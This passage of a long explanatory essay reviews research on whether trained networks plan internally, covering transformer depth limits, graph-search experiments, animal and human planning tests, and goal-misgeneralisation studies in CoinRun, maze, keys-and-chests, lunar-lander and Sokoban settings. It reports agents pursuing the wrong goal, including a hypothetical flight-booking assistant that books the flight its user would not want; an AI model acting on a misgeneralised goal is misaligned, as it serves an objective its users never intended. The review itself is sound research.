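Shah kept his view after companies released models that reason at length before answering. He thinks getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicit goal that engineers could find and replace. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform society will have such a goal.

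### How many steps fit in one pass

Vendrov's budget limits sequential steps as well as total computation. Most large language models are transformers, networks that split text into short pieces called tokens and update their representations of all the tokens layer by layer. At each layer, a token's representation can draw on those of other tokens from the layer below. Within a pass, nothing returns to an earlier layer. If a calculation has a hundred stages and each needs the result of the one before, a network with too few layers cannot reuse them to finish the calculation in that pass.

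Many calculations that look sequential can be done in parallel. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go through the digits one by one, keeping track. A transformer can combine the digits in pairs in its first layer, combine the pairs into fours in its second, and so on, which takes ten layers for 1,024 digits. But longer strings need more layers with this method, and for some problems nobody knows a similar shortcut. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), networks with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve, however wide the layers are, within reasonable limits.

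*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit more precisely. It breaks a network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and defines depth as the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. A sum of four numbers, for example, has a depth of 2, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Google's Gemma 3 models, one pass has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. These figures are much larger than Vendrov's 50 because he counts whole stages, each containing many elementary operations.

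The depth hardly grows with the length of the text. In the largest Gemma model, a text twice as long adds 20 operations to the bound. A *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from each token to the next, behaves differently:

```
transformer, one pass:   depth grows at most like  L × (log T + log D)
recurrent network:       depth grows at most like  (L + T) × log D
```

L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the network's internal representation of a token. For a long text, doubling T nearly doubles the recurrent network's limit.

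Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from a result in complexity theory that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit of practical size can solve every instance of a standard planning problem in which actions have uncertain outcomes. This result concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it does not rule out planning on a small scale. It also bounds how much sequential work could fit in one pass, without showing how much a trained network does.

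Some proofs of the limit are much too weak to apply to real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem that a transformer with L layers must fail at a certain chain of L dependent steps if

```
H × d × p ≤ n^(1 / 2^(4L))
```

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts that fetch information from other tokens), d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the size of the problem. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, n would then have to be about 10^77 before the theorem guaranteed failure, and further layers push it higher still. The paper itself uses the theorem only as motivation.

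Written reasoning lifts the limit because the model feeds each token it writes back into its bottom layer. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that, with suitable weights, a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps could imitate any circuit with T logic gates.

### Training small transformers to find paths

A network doesn't always need a long calculation to find a long route. If it has computed which places can be reached in four steps, and which can be reached in four more steps from each of those, it can combine the two to find the places reachable in eight. The distance can double with every layer. This also avoids much of the computation that Vendrov had in mind, because a network that tracks places doesn't have to examine every route separately.

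Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether training finds such a method. They gave small transformers a graph (a set of points, some joined by one-way links), a start and a goal. The transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal in a single pass. A graph's difficulty depends on its *look-ahead*, roughly the number of steps that must be examined to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. If the goal is five steps away and the only other branch ends after three, the look-ahead is 3, because the wrong branch has run out by then.

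The researchers trained six-layer networks on 883 million graphs with up to 41 points. One network was trained on graphs with randomly placed links, where the look-ahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never more than 6. It did badly on longer look-aheads, including 5, even though 5 occasionally occurred in its training. Another network was trained on "balanced" graphs, where every look-ahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. It did almost perfectly on new graphs of every type the researchers tried.

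If a graph consists only of chains leading away from the start, the start is the only point without an incoming link, and a network could exploit such patterns instead of following the paths. So for the balanced graphs, the researchers added a chain leading into the start, scattered extra points and links around the graph, and shuffled the points' names. This in effect created Vendrov's exception, a task with few regularities to exploit, and training produced a general method. An analysis of the network's internal activity indicated that it works out, for many points at once, which other points can be reached from each.

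The networks learned a method that worked only slightly beyond the look-aheads in their training data. One trained on look-aheads up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer. A network of the same size handled 20 when its training included 20, so the limit wasn't a lack of layers. The researchers found that the network often combined smaller sets of reachable points than it could have, and they point out that training gave it no reason to do better. By contrast, the maze-solving program in the compression argument works for every maze as soon as training finds it.

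Larger graphs were harder to learn. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples each, and counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training distribution. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero. With graphs of up to 31 points, making the network bigger did not reliably reduce the training it needed. Letting a network write out its steps one at a time made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult.

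Saparov and colleagues suggest that future transformers will not learn to search robustly with standard training, although they say much larger models or a different order of training examples might change this. Their networks were tiny compared with commercial language models, so the prediction extrapolates a long way from their results. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the choice of training data can determine whether the same network learns a general method.

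Harder training data can also favour rules of thumb. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyses networks trained to tell whether points in a graph are connected. A network with L layers can follow connections across up to 3^L steps, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. If most training graphs are within that range, training rewards the correct method, and graphs with unconnected parts penalise guessing. If too many connected graphs are beyond it, the correct method misses their connections, and training favours a shortcut based on how many links each point has. Giving more weight to graphs within range suppressed the shortcut, both in standard transformers and in the simplified ones that the theory covers. This is a problem for the argument that variety favours search, because varied data that includes many cases too deep for the network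 can favour a rule of thumb instead.

### A search that training provably learns

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study a transformer that writes down its search as it goes. It searches depth-first, following one branch until it reaches a dead end, then going back to the last point with an untried branch. They prove that two layers are enough if the network's width grows a little faster than the number of points in the graph. A single layer would need a capacity that grows with the square of that number.

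With more layers, a transformer can also look ahead before each move. It checks whether any unvisited neighbour is close enough to the goal, goes there if so, and otherwise continues the ordinary search. For k layers, where k is at least 3, the distance it can see is:

```
look-ahead = 1 + 2^(k−3)
```

That gives 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it shows that such networks exist but not that training would find them. The formula isn't an upper limit either, since the six-layer networks trained by Saparov and colleagues handled look-aheads of 20, though the two papers define the term slightly differently. A longer look-ahead also doesn't guarantee the shortest path, because the network may choose any neighbour within range of the goal.

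Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only the two-layer network, which doesn't look ahead. They fix the first layer and parts of the second in advance, and train only the weights that decide which tokens the second layer draws on. They also choose the starting values carefully, because if all these weights start equal, the part that handles backtracking may never become active.

The training data are just as special, consisting of a single graph shape and one search through part of it, with the points renamed in every possible way. There are about 21 trillion ways to rename 16 points, and the experiments used random samples of them. Because every name is equally likely to appear anywhere, the network cannot learn that a particular point is usually the right choice. This symmetry also makes the proof possible by reducing the 1,024 trainable numbers in a 16-point version to eight that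 matter. In the experiments, the network trained on only this shape but learned to make correct moves in 300 random graphs, including ones with loops.

Every training example is a record of a depth-first search, so the loss rewards the network for reproducing each step, including the steps back. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can reach a search procedure when the examples demonstrate one, but not that it would produce search rather than a rule of thumb if training rewarded only reaching the goal. Saparov and colleagues come closer to testing that, because their examples gave only the next point on a correct path. Their networks learned a general method only when the graphs made simpler ones fail.

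## Tests of planning from animal and human learning

Psychologists were trying to distinguish planning from habit long before anyone trained a neural network on mazes. In a familiar maze, a rat that knows where the food is behaves like one that has only learned which turns to take. So experimenters train the animal, change one thing and record its first choices after the change. Later choices are less informative, because even an animal acting purely from habit will improve once it has experienced the new conditions.

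### Blocked paths and unrewarded practice

In the 1940s the American psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues taught rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and let the rats choose among many new paths that fanned out. According to the American radio station WVAS (2013), rats that had only learned which movements brought food should have taken path 9 or 10, which were most like the old one. Rats with a mental map would have known that the food was ahead and to the right, and the rats chose path 6, which pointed that way.

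The result is weaker than it sounds. Path 6 was the most popular choice, but only just over a third of the rats took it, and they could have been heading for a lamp near the food box. Even a rat that remembered where the food was could have headed in that direction without comparing routes, like an agent that moves towards the cheese wherever the way is open. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, says that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies and that the evidence as a whole is not simple. It mentions one scholar who thinks the idea of a cognitive map is no longer useful, and another who thinks researchers should stop assuming that mammals form such maps.

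In an earlier experiment, in 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days without any food at the end. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food there, and by the next day these rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food in the maze every day. They had evidently learned the layout without being rewarded for it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

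Latent learning is hard to explain if animals learn only by repeating what brought them food. In reinforcement learning, such methods are called *model-free*. They adjust a stored value or tendency for each action according to the rewards that followed it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods need a lot of experience and have to relearn their policy when the environment starts to work differently. A *model-based* learner instead learns what leads to what, and uses this to predict the consequences of its actions when it chooses.

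### Food the animal no longer wants

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave rats two kinds of food pellet, one they earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived whatever they did. They then took the lever away and made some rats sick after they ate the earned pellets and others sick after they ate the free ones. Finally they put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned from their taste that it was no longer worthwhile, and even a pure habit would have faded.

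The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Pressing the lever had never made them sick, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more practice went on pressing for pellets they no longer wanted, which is the standard sign of a habit.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) names latent learning and devaluation as the findings in which behaviour shows the hallmarks of model-based planning. In both, the experimenters change the value of an outcome but not the way to reach it. A blocked path is the opposite case, because the food keeps its value but the old actions no longer lead to it. The difference matters because it is possible to adapt to new rewards without planning.

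### Stored predictions of the future

A learner could store a prediction of where it will end up from each place, and keep a separate record of how good each place is. The stored prediction is called the *successor representation*. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

```
V(s) = Σ over s' of  M(s, s') × R(s')
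```

V(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s') is the reward in state s', and M(s, s') is how much time the learner expects to spend in s' after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. A learner can learn M from experience with much the same updates that a model-free learner uses for values. If the reward in one state changes, the learner changes one entry of R, and the values of all the states that lead there change too, without the learner having to imagine the steps in between.

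This is enough to explain latent learning. A rat that wanders through the maze for ten days learns M, and when it finds the food it only has to learn R. But M depends on how the learner usually behaves. A rat that always turned left while exploring would have no useful predictions about what lies to the right.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people with a task that distinguishes between stored values, stored predictions and planning. The task has six states. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. People first learn both sequences, so they should prefer to start from state 1.

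In the next phase, people start only from states 3 and 4. For the *reward* change, the experimenters swap the payments, so state 5 pays 1 and state 6 pays 10. For the *transition* change, they keep the original payments but swap the links, so state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. People then choose between states 1 and 2, which they have not visited since the change. State 2 is now the better choice in both cases.

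A learner with stored values still values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1. It has corrected its values for states 3 and 4, but it can only correct the value of state 1 by going through state 1 again. It therefore wrongly picks state 1 both times.

A learner with a successor representation has stored that state 1 leads to state 5 and state 2 to state 6. When the rewards change, it multiplies these predictions by the new rewards and correctly picks state 2. When the links change, it learns new predictions for states 3 and 4, but it still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5. Because the reward at state 5 is still 10, it wrongly picks state 1. A planner follows the current links from each starting state and chooses correctly in both cases.

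| Learner | Rewards swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | State 1 worth 10, state 2 worth 1: picks 1 | State 1 worth 10, state 2 worth 1: picks 1 |
| Stored predictions | State 1 worth 1, state 2 worth 10: picks 2 | State 1 worth 10, state 2 worth 1: picks 1 |
| Planning | State 1 worth 1, state 2 worth 10: picks 2 | State 1 worth 1, state 2 worth 10: picks 2 |

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to both changes, but more readily to swapped rewards than to swapped links. None of the three learners in the table does this alone, but a mixture of the last two would. A person who gave equal weight to stored predictions and to planning would value state 2 at 10 and state 1 at 1 after the reward change, but would value both at 5.5 after the link change and so have no preference. A group in which some people plan and others don't could also produce the same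 average.

Researchers had assumed that either change would reveal planning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which models the same kind of experiment, explains that both alter a reward some steps away from states that people do not revisit before they choose. Since the 2017 result, success with changed rewards is no longer good evidence of planning. The same is true of devaluation. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a goal-directed animal that has eaten its fill should cut back at once, while one that relies on stored values should do so only after it has experienced the food it no longer wants. An animal with a successor representation should also cut back at once if the sequence of actions is well practised, but not if the sequence has recently changed.

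Success with changed links is better evidence of planning, but it doesn't show when the planning happens. A learner might replay its memories in a pause between the second phase and the choice, going from state 1 to state 3 and then along the new link to state 6, and lower the stored value of state 1. It would then only need to look up two stored values to make the choice. An experimenter can make this less likely by asking for the choice immediately after the change.

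### The two-step task

Changing the rules once gives an experimenter one informative choice per person, but Daw and colleagues designed a task that gives hundreds. On each trial, a person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a pink state and right to a blue one. In either state, the person then makes a second choice that may win money. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the usual transition happens 70 per cent of the time and the rare one 30 per cent, and the chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person always has something to learn.

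Suppose someone chooses left, arrives in the blue state by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left led to a win. A planner concludes that the blue state is currently good and switches to right, which leads there more often. The two learners also disagree after a rare transition without a win, as the table shows.

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
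|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices showed both influences. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* places the human results between the two patterns.

A score would not have revealed this. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy on the original task. Part of the reason is that the two first choices win almost equally often. In a typical case, the best option in the pink state wins 60 per cent of the time and the best in the blue state 50 per cent. Going left then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57 per cent of the time, and going right wins 53 per cent. Because the difference is so small, training a network on this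 version would also do little to favour planning.

### A network trained without a planner

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a version of the two-step task in which the first choice has a larger effect on the chance of reward. Each first action leads to its usual state 75 per cent of the time, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the better state changes at random from one episode to the next. As in the example of the mouse on the icy floor, the better first action is therefore rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent.

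Researchers trained a small recurrent network that carries its internal activity from trial to trial and receives its last action and last reward as inputs. The training method was model-free and had no planning procedure, yet the trained network showed the pattern of choices expected from a planner. When the researchers withheld the reward information, the network's performance fell to chance.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) repeated this with chances of winning that changed within an episode, as part of a theory that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way. They froze the weights before testing, so the network could adapt only through its internal activity. The network showed the planner's pattern in eight separate training runs. They also measured the gap between expected and actual reward in one network. This gap closely followed a model-based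 algorithm's predictions (r² = 0.89) and was practically unrelated to the model-free predictions.

These experiments show that model-free training can produce a network whose own way of learning differs from the training method. It is less clear whether the network plans. The 2016 paper notes that the pattern has other interpretations, citing work by Thomas Akam and his colleagues.

### Habits that look like plans

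Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed through simulations that model-free strategies can pass for model-based ones in the two-step task. The simplest way to see how is to write down a habit that depends on where the last trial ended and whether it brought a win:

```
win in pink      →  go left        no win in pink   →  go right
win in blue      →  go right       no win in blue   →  go left
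```

Someone who went left, reached blue by a rare transition and won will now go right, as a planner would. The rule also matches a planner's choices in the other three rows of the table. Model-free training could easily produce these four entries if the learner treats the last outcome as part of its current situation. The rule does not represent how likely left is to lead to pink.

The rule also does well. In the 2016 version, the last outcome correctly indicates the better state nine times out of ten, so the rule picks the better first action that often and wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the time. A planner who knew for certain which state was better would win 70 per cent of the time, and someone who tossed a coin would win 50 per cent.

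A learner with a slightly longer memory could close even this gap by keeping a running tally of the signs in favour of pink and blue, then going left if pink is ahead and right if blue is. In the 2016 task every outcome is equally informative, so this learner makes the same choices as a perfect planner on every trial, apart from ties. No analysis of its choices could separate the two. Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that the influence of several earlier trials on rats' choices rules out one model-free explanation, and that the network's choices showed a similar influence. This kind of evidence excludes the rule with four entries, which ignores everything before the last trial, but not the tally.

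Akam and colleagues also warn that modifications to the task that look harmless can create misleading correlations. The 2016 version provides a good illustration. Imagine a learner who has already settled on the better first action and takes it 80 per cent of the time, whatever happened on the last trial. Its chances of repeating the last action are:

| Last trial | Chance of repeating |
|---|---|
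| Usual transition, win | 78 per cent |
| Rare transition, win | 38 per cent |
| Usual transition, no win | 38 per cent |
| Rare transition, no win | 78 per cent |

The learner's choices look like planning, although it no longer reacts to outcomes. If it wins after a usual transition, or fails to win after a rare one, it has usually taken the better action, and it will probably take that action again. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* is about how changing the task alters what each strategy predicts.

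Networks seem to learn something like the tally. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several kinds of algorithm to their choices. Model-based algorithms fitted well overall, and so did *latent-state* algorithms, which infer the task's hidden condition and act accordingly. But only the latent-state algorithms correctly predicted the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the networks' internal activity came to resemble these algorithms more closely with more training. This is a short conference abstract about one task, but it is direct evidence that a network can look like a planner under the usual analysis while doing something else.

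*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a written version of the two-step task and concluded from its answers that it relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. The usual pattern of answers is too weak to support that conclusion, for the same reasons as with the recurrent networks.

### Changes that the learner has not practised

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a corrected version of the task. The experimenters occasionally reverse the transitions, so that left now usually leads to blue. A learner with the habit of going left after a win in pink then usually ends up in the wrong place, while a learner who keeps track of the transitions can adjust. The reversals prevent such habits because, in the long run, the location of a win no longer predicts the right first action.

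That reasoning works for an animal that has to discover each reversal for itself, but a network may train on so many reversals that they become routine. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent that trained for 1.6 million trials (16,000 episodes of 100) on a version of the task with switching transitions. The agent also received an input indicating which transitions were in force. With that input, the habit needs only eight entries, four for each of the two settings. Without it, a network could still infer the setting from recent transitions and use the same eight entries.

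The strength of these tests therefore depends on whether the learner has practised responding to the change. Swapping links is a stronger test than swapping rewards because neither stored values nor a successor representation is enough to pass it, but only if the learner has not trained on the same swaps. The six-state design has two ways to link the middle states to the end states and two ways to place the larger reward, so a network trained on all four combinations could memorise the right answer to each.

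A larger version of the test is much harder to pass from memory. Suppose there are ten starting states, each followed by its own middle state, and each middle state leads to a different one of ten end states, only one of which gives a reward. The links between middle and end states can be arranged in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. Researchers could train a network on a few thousand of these arrangements and test it on the rest, showing it the new links only from the middle states onwards. If it still picked the right starting state, it could not be relying on a memorised list of arrangements or on outdated predictions, and must be using the new links in some way.

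Even then, the network might plan in the psychologists' sense without literally searching. It could start from the rewarded end state, look up which middle state leads there, and then look up which starting state leads to that middle state. It would find the right starting state in two steps without evaluating the other nine.

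## Trained agents in altered mazes, games and maps

Researchers have tested trained networks by changing the task after training. Some move the goal to see what the agent is heading for, while others make the task longer or more complicated to see whether the agent can still do it. Moving the goal has given the clearest results, but they provide very little evidence about whether an agent searches.

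### A coin in a new place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

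An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. When researchers repeated the experiment in the paper *CoinRun* (2023), their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. They thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference, because the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward with or without a visible coin.

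In training, the coin and the wall were always together at the right-hand end, so the agent could have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The same experiment gives some evidence about how the agent chooses its moves. The network has two outputs, an *actor* that picks the moves and a *critic* that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, just before the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. If the agent had picked its moves by comparing these estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The network therefore computes something that looks like an objective, but the agent's moves do not maximise it. The agent could still be searching for a way to get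 as far right as possible, but a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would explain the results just as well.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agents also went for coins in the other four fifths.

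### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and when they moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In the five-by-five example, a table, a simple rule or a search could each explain why the mouse went to the empty corner. The real experiment rules out more explanations. Its mazes have dead ends and only one route between any two squares, so a mouse that only went up or right would usually get stuck. Following a wall does lead to every square, but this requires keeping track of the direction of travel, and the network had no memory of earlier moves.

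Even so, the mouse need not compare routes. A maze of this kind can be solved with a pencil by shading every square that has only one unshaded way out, except the mouse's square and the corner, until none are left. The unshaded squares are then the route. This method removes dead ends without evaluating any complete route, and a network could apply it to all parts of the picture at once. The mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it uses this method or another.

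The mouse's preference for the corner was hard to remove. The researchers trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. These agents did better when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used the corner as a guide unless the training region was quite large.

In another version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The mouse went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to pass the red line to get there. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the mouse could not have learned from the reward which one mattered.

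Their last experiment used Barnett's game of keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opened chests earn a reward. Keys were scarce in training, with twice as many chests as keys, but the test reversed that ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

More revealingly, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. No sequence of moves leads to them, so an agent that searched and correctly predicted the results of its moves would not have tried. A rule of thumb of moving towards anything that looks like a key easily explains the mistake. An agent that searched could also make it, but only if its map wrongly included the display as part of the maze.

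An experimenter can work out in advance on which levels the two goals will lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, both agents need every key they can get and both open chests, so their behaviour differs little. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it cannot use, and its regret, measured in chests, goes up. An experimenter who tested only on levels of the first kind would learn almost nothing about which goal an agent has, however many levels it played.

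### Wrong goals with and without a search

Barnett's spacecraft that steers to red ground shows how little machinery these failures require. It is a lunar lander, and what really marks a landing pad is the pair of flags around it, not the colour. The lander could learn three rules:

```
red ground to the left     →  left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
red ground to the right    →  left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
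red ground straight below  →  both thrusters 35%
```

If the real pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby, the lander steers smoothly into the crater. It has kept its skill but uses it to reach the wrong place, and it does so without predicting where a thruster setting will take it or comparing settings.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea of goal misgeneralisation to image classifiers, which are even less likely to plan. They describe an earlier study in which experimenters deliberately trained a classifier on photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. Saying that it pursues the goal of detecting snow only describes which feature it uses.

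A program that certainly searches can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer, Alice, by watching her choose. It gives every available flight a score and books the one with the highest. The search is built in, and the assistant learns only how much weight to give to price, stops and flying at night. If prices are in hundreds of dollars and "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, Alice's preferences and the ones that the assistant happens to learn are:

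```
Alice:       score = −price − 5 × stops − 3 × night
assistant:   score = +price − 5 × stops + 2 × night
```

Alice once chose a non-stop night flight for $700 over a night flight with one stop for $400 and a day flight with one stop for $800. She scores these flights −10, −12 and −13, while the assistant scores them 9, 1 and 3, so her choice scores highest either way. In the next choice the assistant saw, which was similar, the same flight again scored highest on both scales. But suppose Alice can now choose between a non-stop day flight for $300 and a non-stop night flight for $900. She would score them −3 and −12, but the assistant scores them 3 and 11, so it books the night flight even though she would much prefer the day flight.

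A report that recorded only what each system went for would not distinguish the lander from the booking assistant. Langosco and colleagues accordingly write that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. To tell a lander that plans from one that follows the three rules, an experimenter would have to change the problem as well as the colours. For example, a lander following the rules would fly into a ridge placed between it and the red ground.

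Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell whether an agent that scores badly is still pursuing something. It compares how probable a path is if it came from an "agent" that heads for some square with how probable it is if it came from a "device" that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. They tested the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the same as for paths that led to the real goal. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

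This is a good test of whether an agent has lost its skill or its goal, but the devices are a very weak alternative to search because they have no information about their position. A table that stores one move for each of the 400 squares would give the shortest path to the old goal from anywhere in the grid, and the method would count it as an agent.

Sometimes an agent's failure may come from what it knows about the world. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent kept learning while it earned a reward for every tree it chopped down. Trees grow back faster when more are left. With five trees standing, the chance of a new one at each step is about 22 per cent, with one tree it is about 9 per cent, and with none it is one in a million. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that there were nearly always about ten trees, and getting better always increased its reward. It then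 became good enough to cut down all the trees in most of its worlds, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

An agent that foresaw the consequences would have spared the last tree, so the failure is evidence that this agent wasn't planning with a correct model of the forest. The failure doesn't show whether the agent was planning with a bad model or just had a habit of chopping. It had hardly ever seen a world with few trees, so even a planner might not have known how slowly they would grow back.

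### Sokoban with more boxes

Experiments that make the problem harder test for search more directly. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network can learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. They judged planning by behaviour, partly because they were unsure how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. By their criteria, an agent that plans should cope with new arrangements, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time to think.

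Their main test was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. They trained a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. The training set had 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid.

The network solved 99 per cent of new levels of the same kind. A much larger network without recurrence solved 96 per cent, an agent built to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84 per cent, and two networks designed to mirror planning algorithms solved 57 and 56 per cent. A high score on new levels therefore does not show which of these systems contains something like a planner.

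The researchers then added boxes without enlarging the grid. With seven boxes, the recurrent network's success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, and that of a smaller version fell by 18.5 points. Earlier researchers had reported a drop of 34 points for the agent with built-in simulations. That agent certainly looked ahead, yet its success rate fell the most, so the size of the drop does not show whether a system searches.

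Extra boxes are also a weaker test than they seem, because a rule such as "push the nearest box to a free target and keep boxes out of corners" works for any number of boxes that don't get in one another's way. Levels in which the boxes do interfere are more informative, and the "medium" levels made by Guez and colleagues partly serve this purpose. They trained a small network whose memory they wiped at every step, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts, so any shortcut it relied on had failed on those levels. The best networks still solved about 95 per cent of new medium levels after training.

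The harder set consists of levels that a stronger, recurrent network failed to solve. A version with nine layers solved 80 per cent of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree-search program guided by a small network solved 94 per cent but took ten hours. If the nine-layer network searches, it does so much less thoroughly than the program.

After training on only 10,000 levels, the larger recurrent network solved new levels at a rate 6.5 percentage points lower than training levels, while the smaller network's rate was 33.5 points lower. The larger network's small drop is good evidence that it learned something general about Sokoban rather than memorising levels, but this could be either a set of good rules for pushing boxes or a way of working out a plan.

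### Time to think

Guez and colleagues looked for planning more directly by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the trained network could keep processing the same picture. This raised the success rate on medium levels by about 5 percentage points. The extra steps did not help a simpler recurrent network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and found that six steps of waiting improved its performance by 4.7 points, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. Waiting helped most in levels with long solutions. In levels that the agent could solve only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. This is a greedy mistake, because placing a box quickly earns a reward but can block the way for the others.

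The researchers then noticed that the agent sometimes delayed itself by walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. They counted 13,702 of these circles on medium levels, most of them near the start. When they made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they held the agent still just as it was about to walk in a circle, it often carried on afterwards as if it had walked the circle. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it made the same moves as it would have made after the circle for the next 30 steps or more.

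A further experiment used agents trained with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. Most of the circles evidently gave the network time to compute, though a few may have been accidents.

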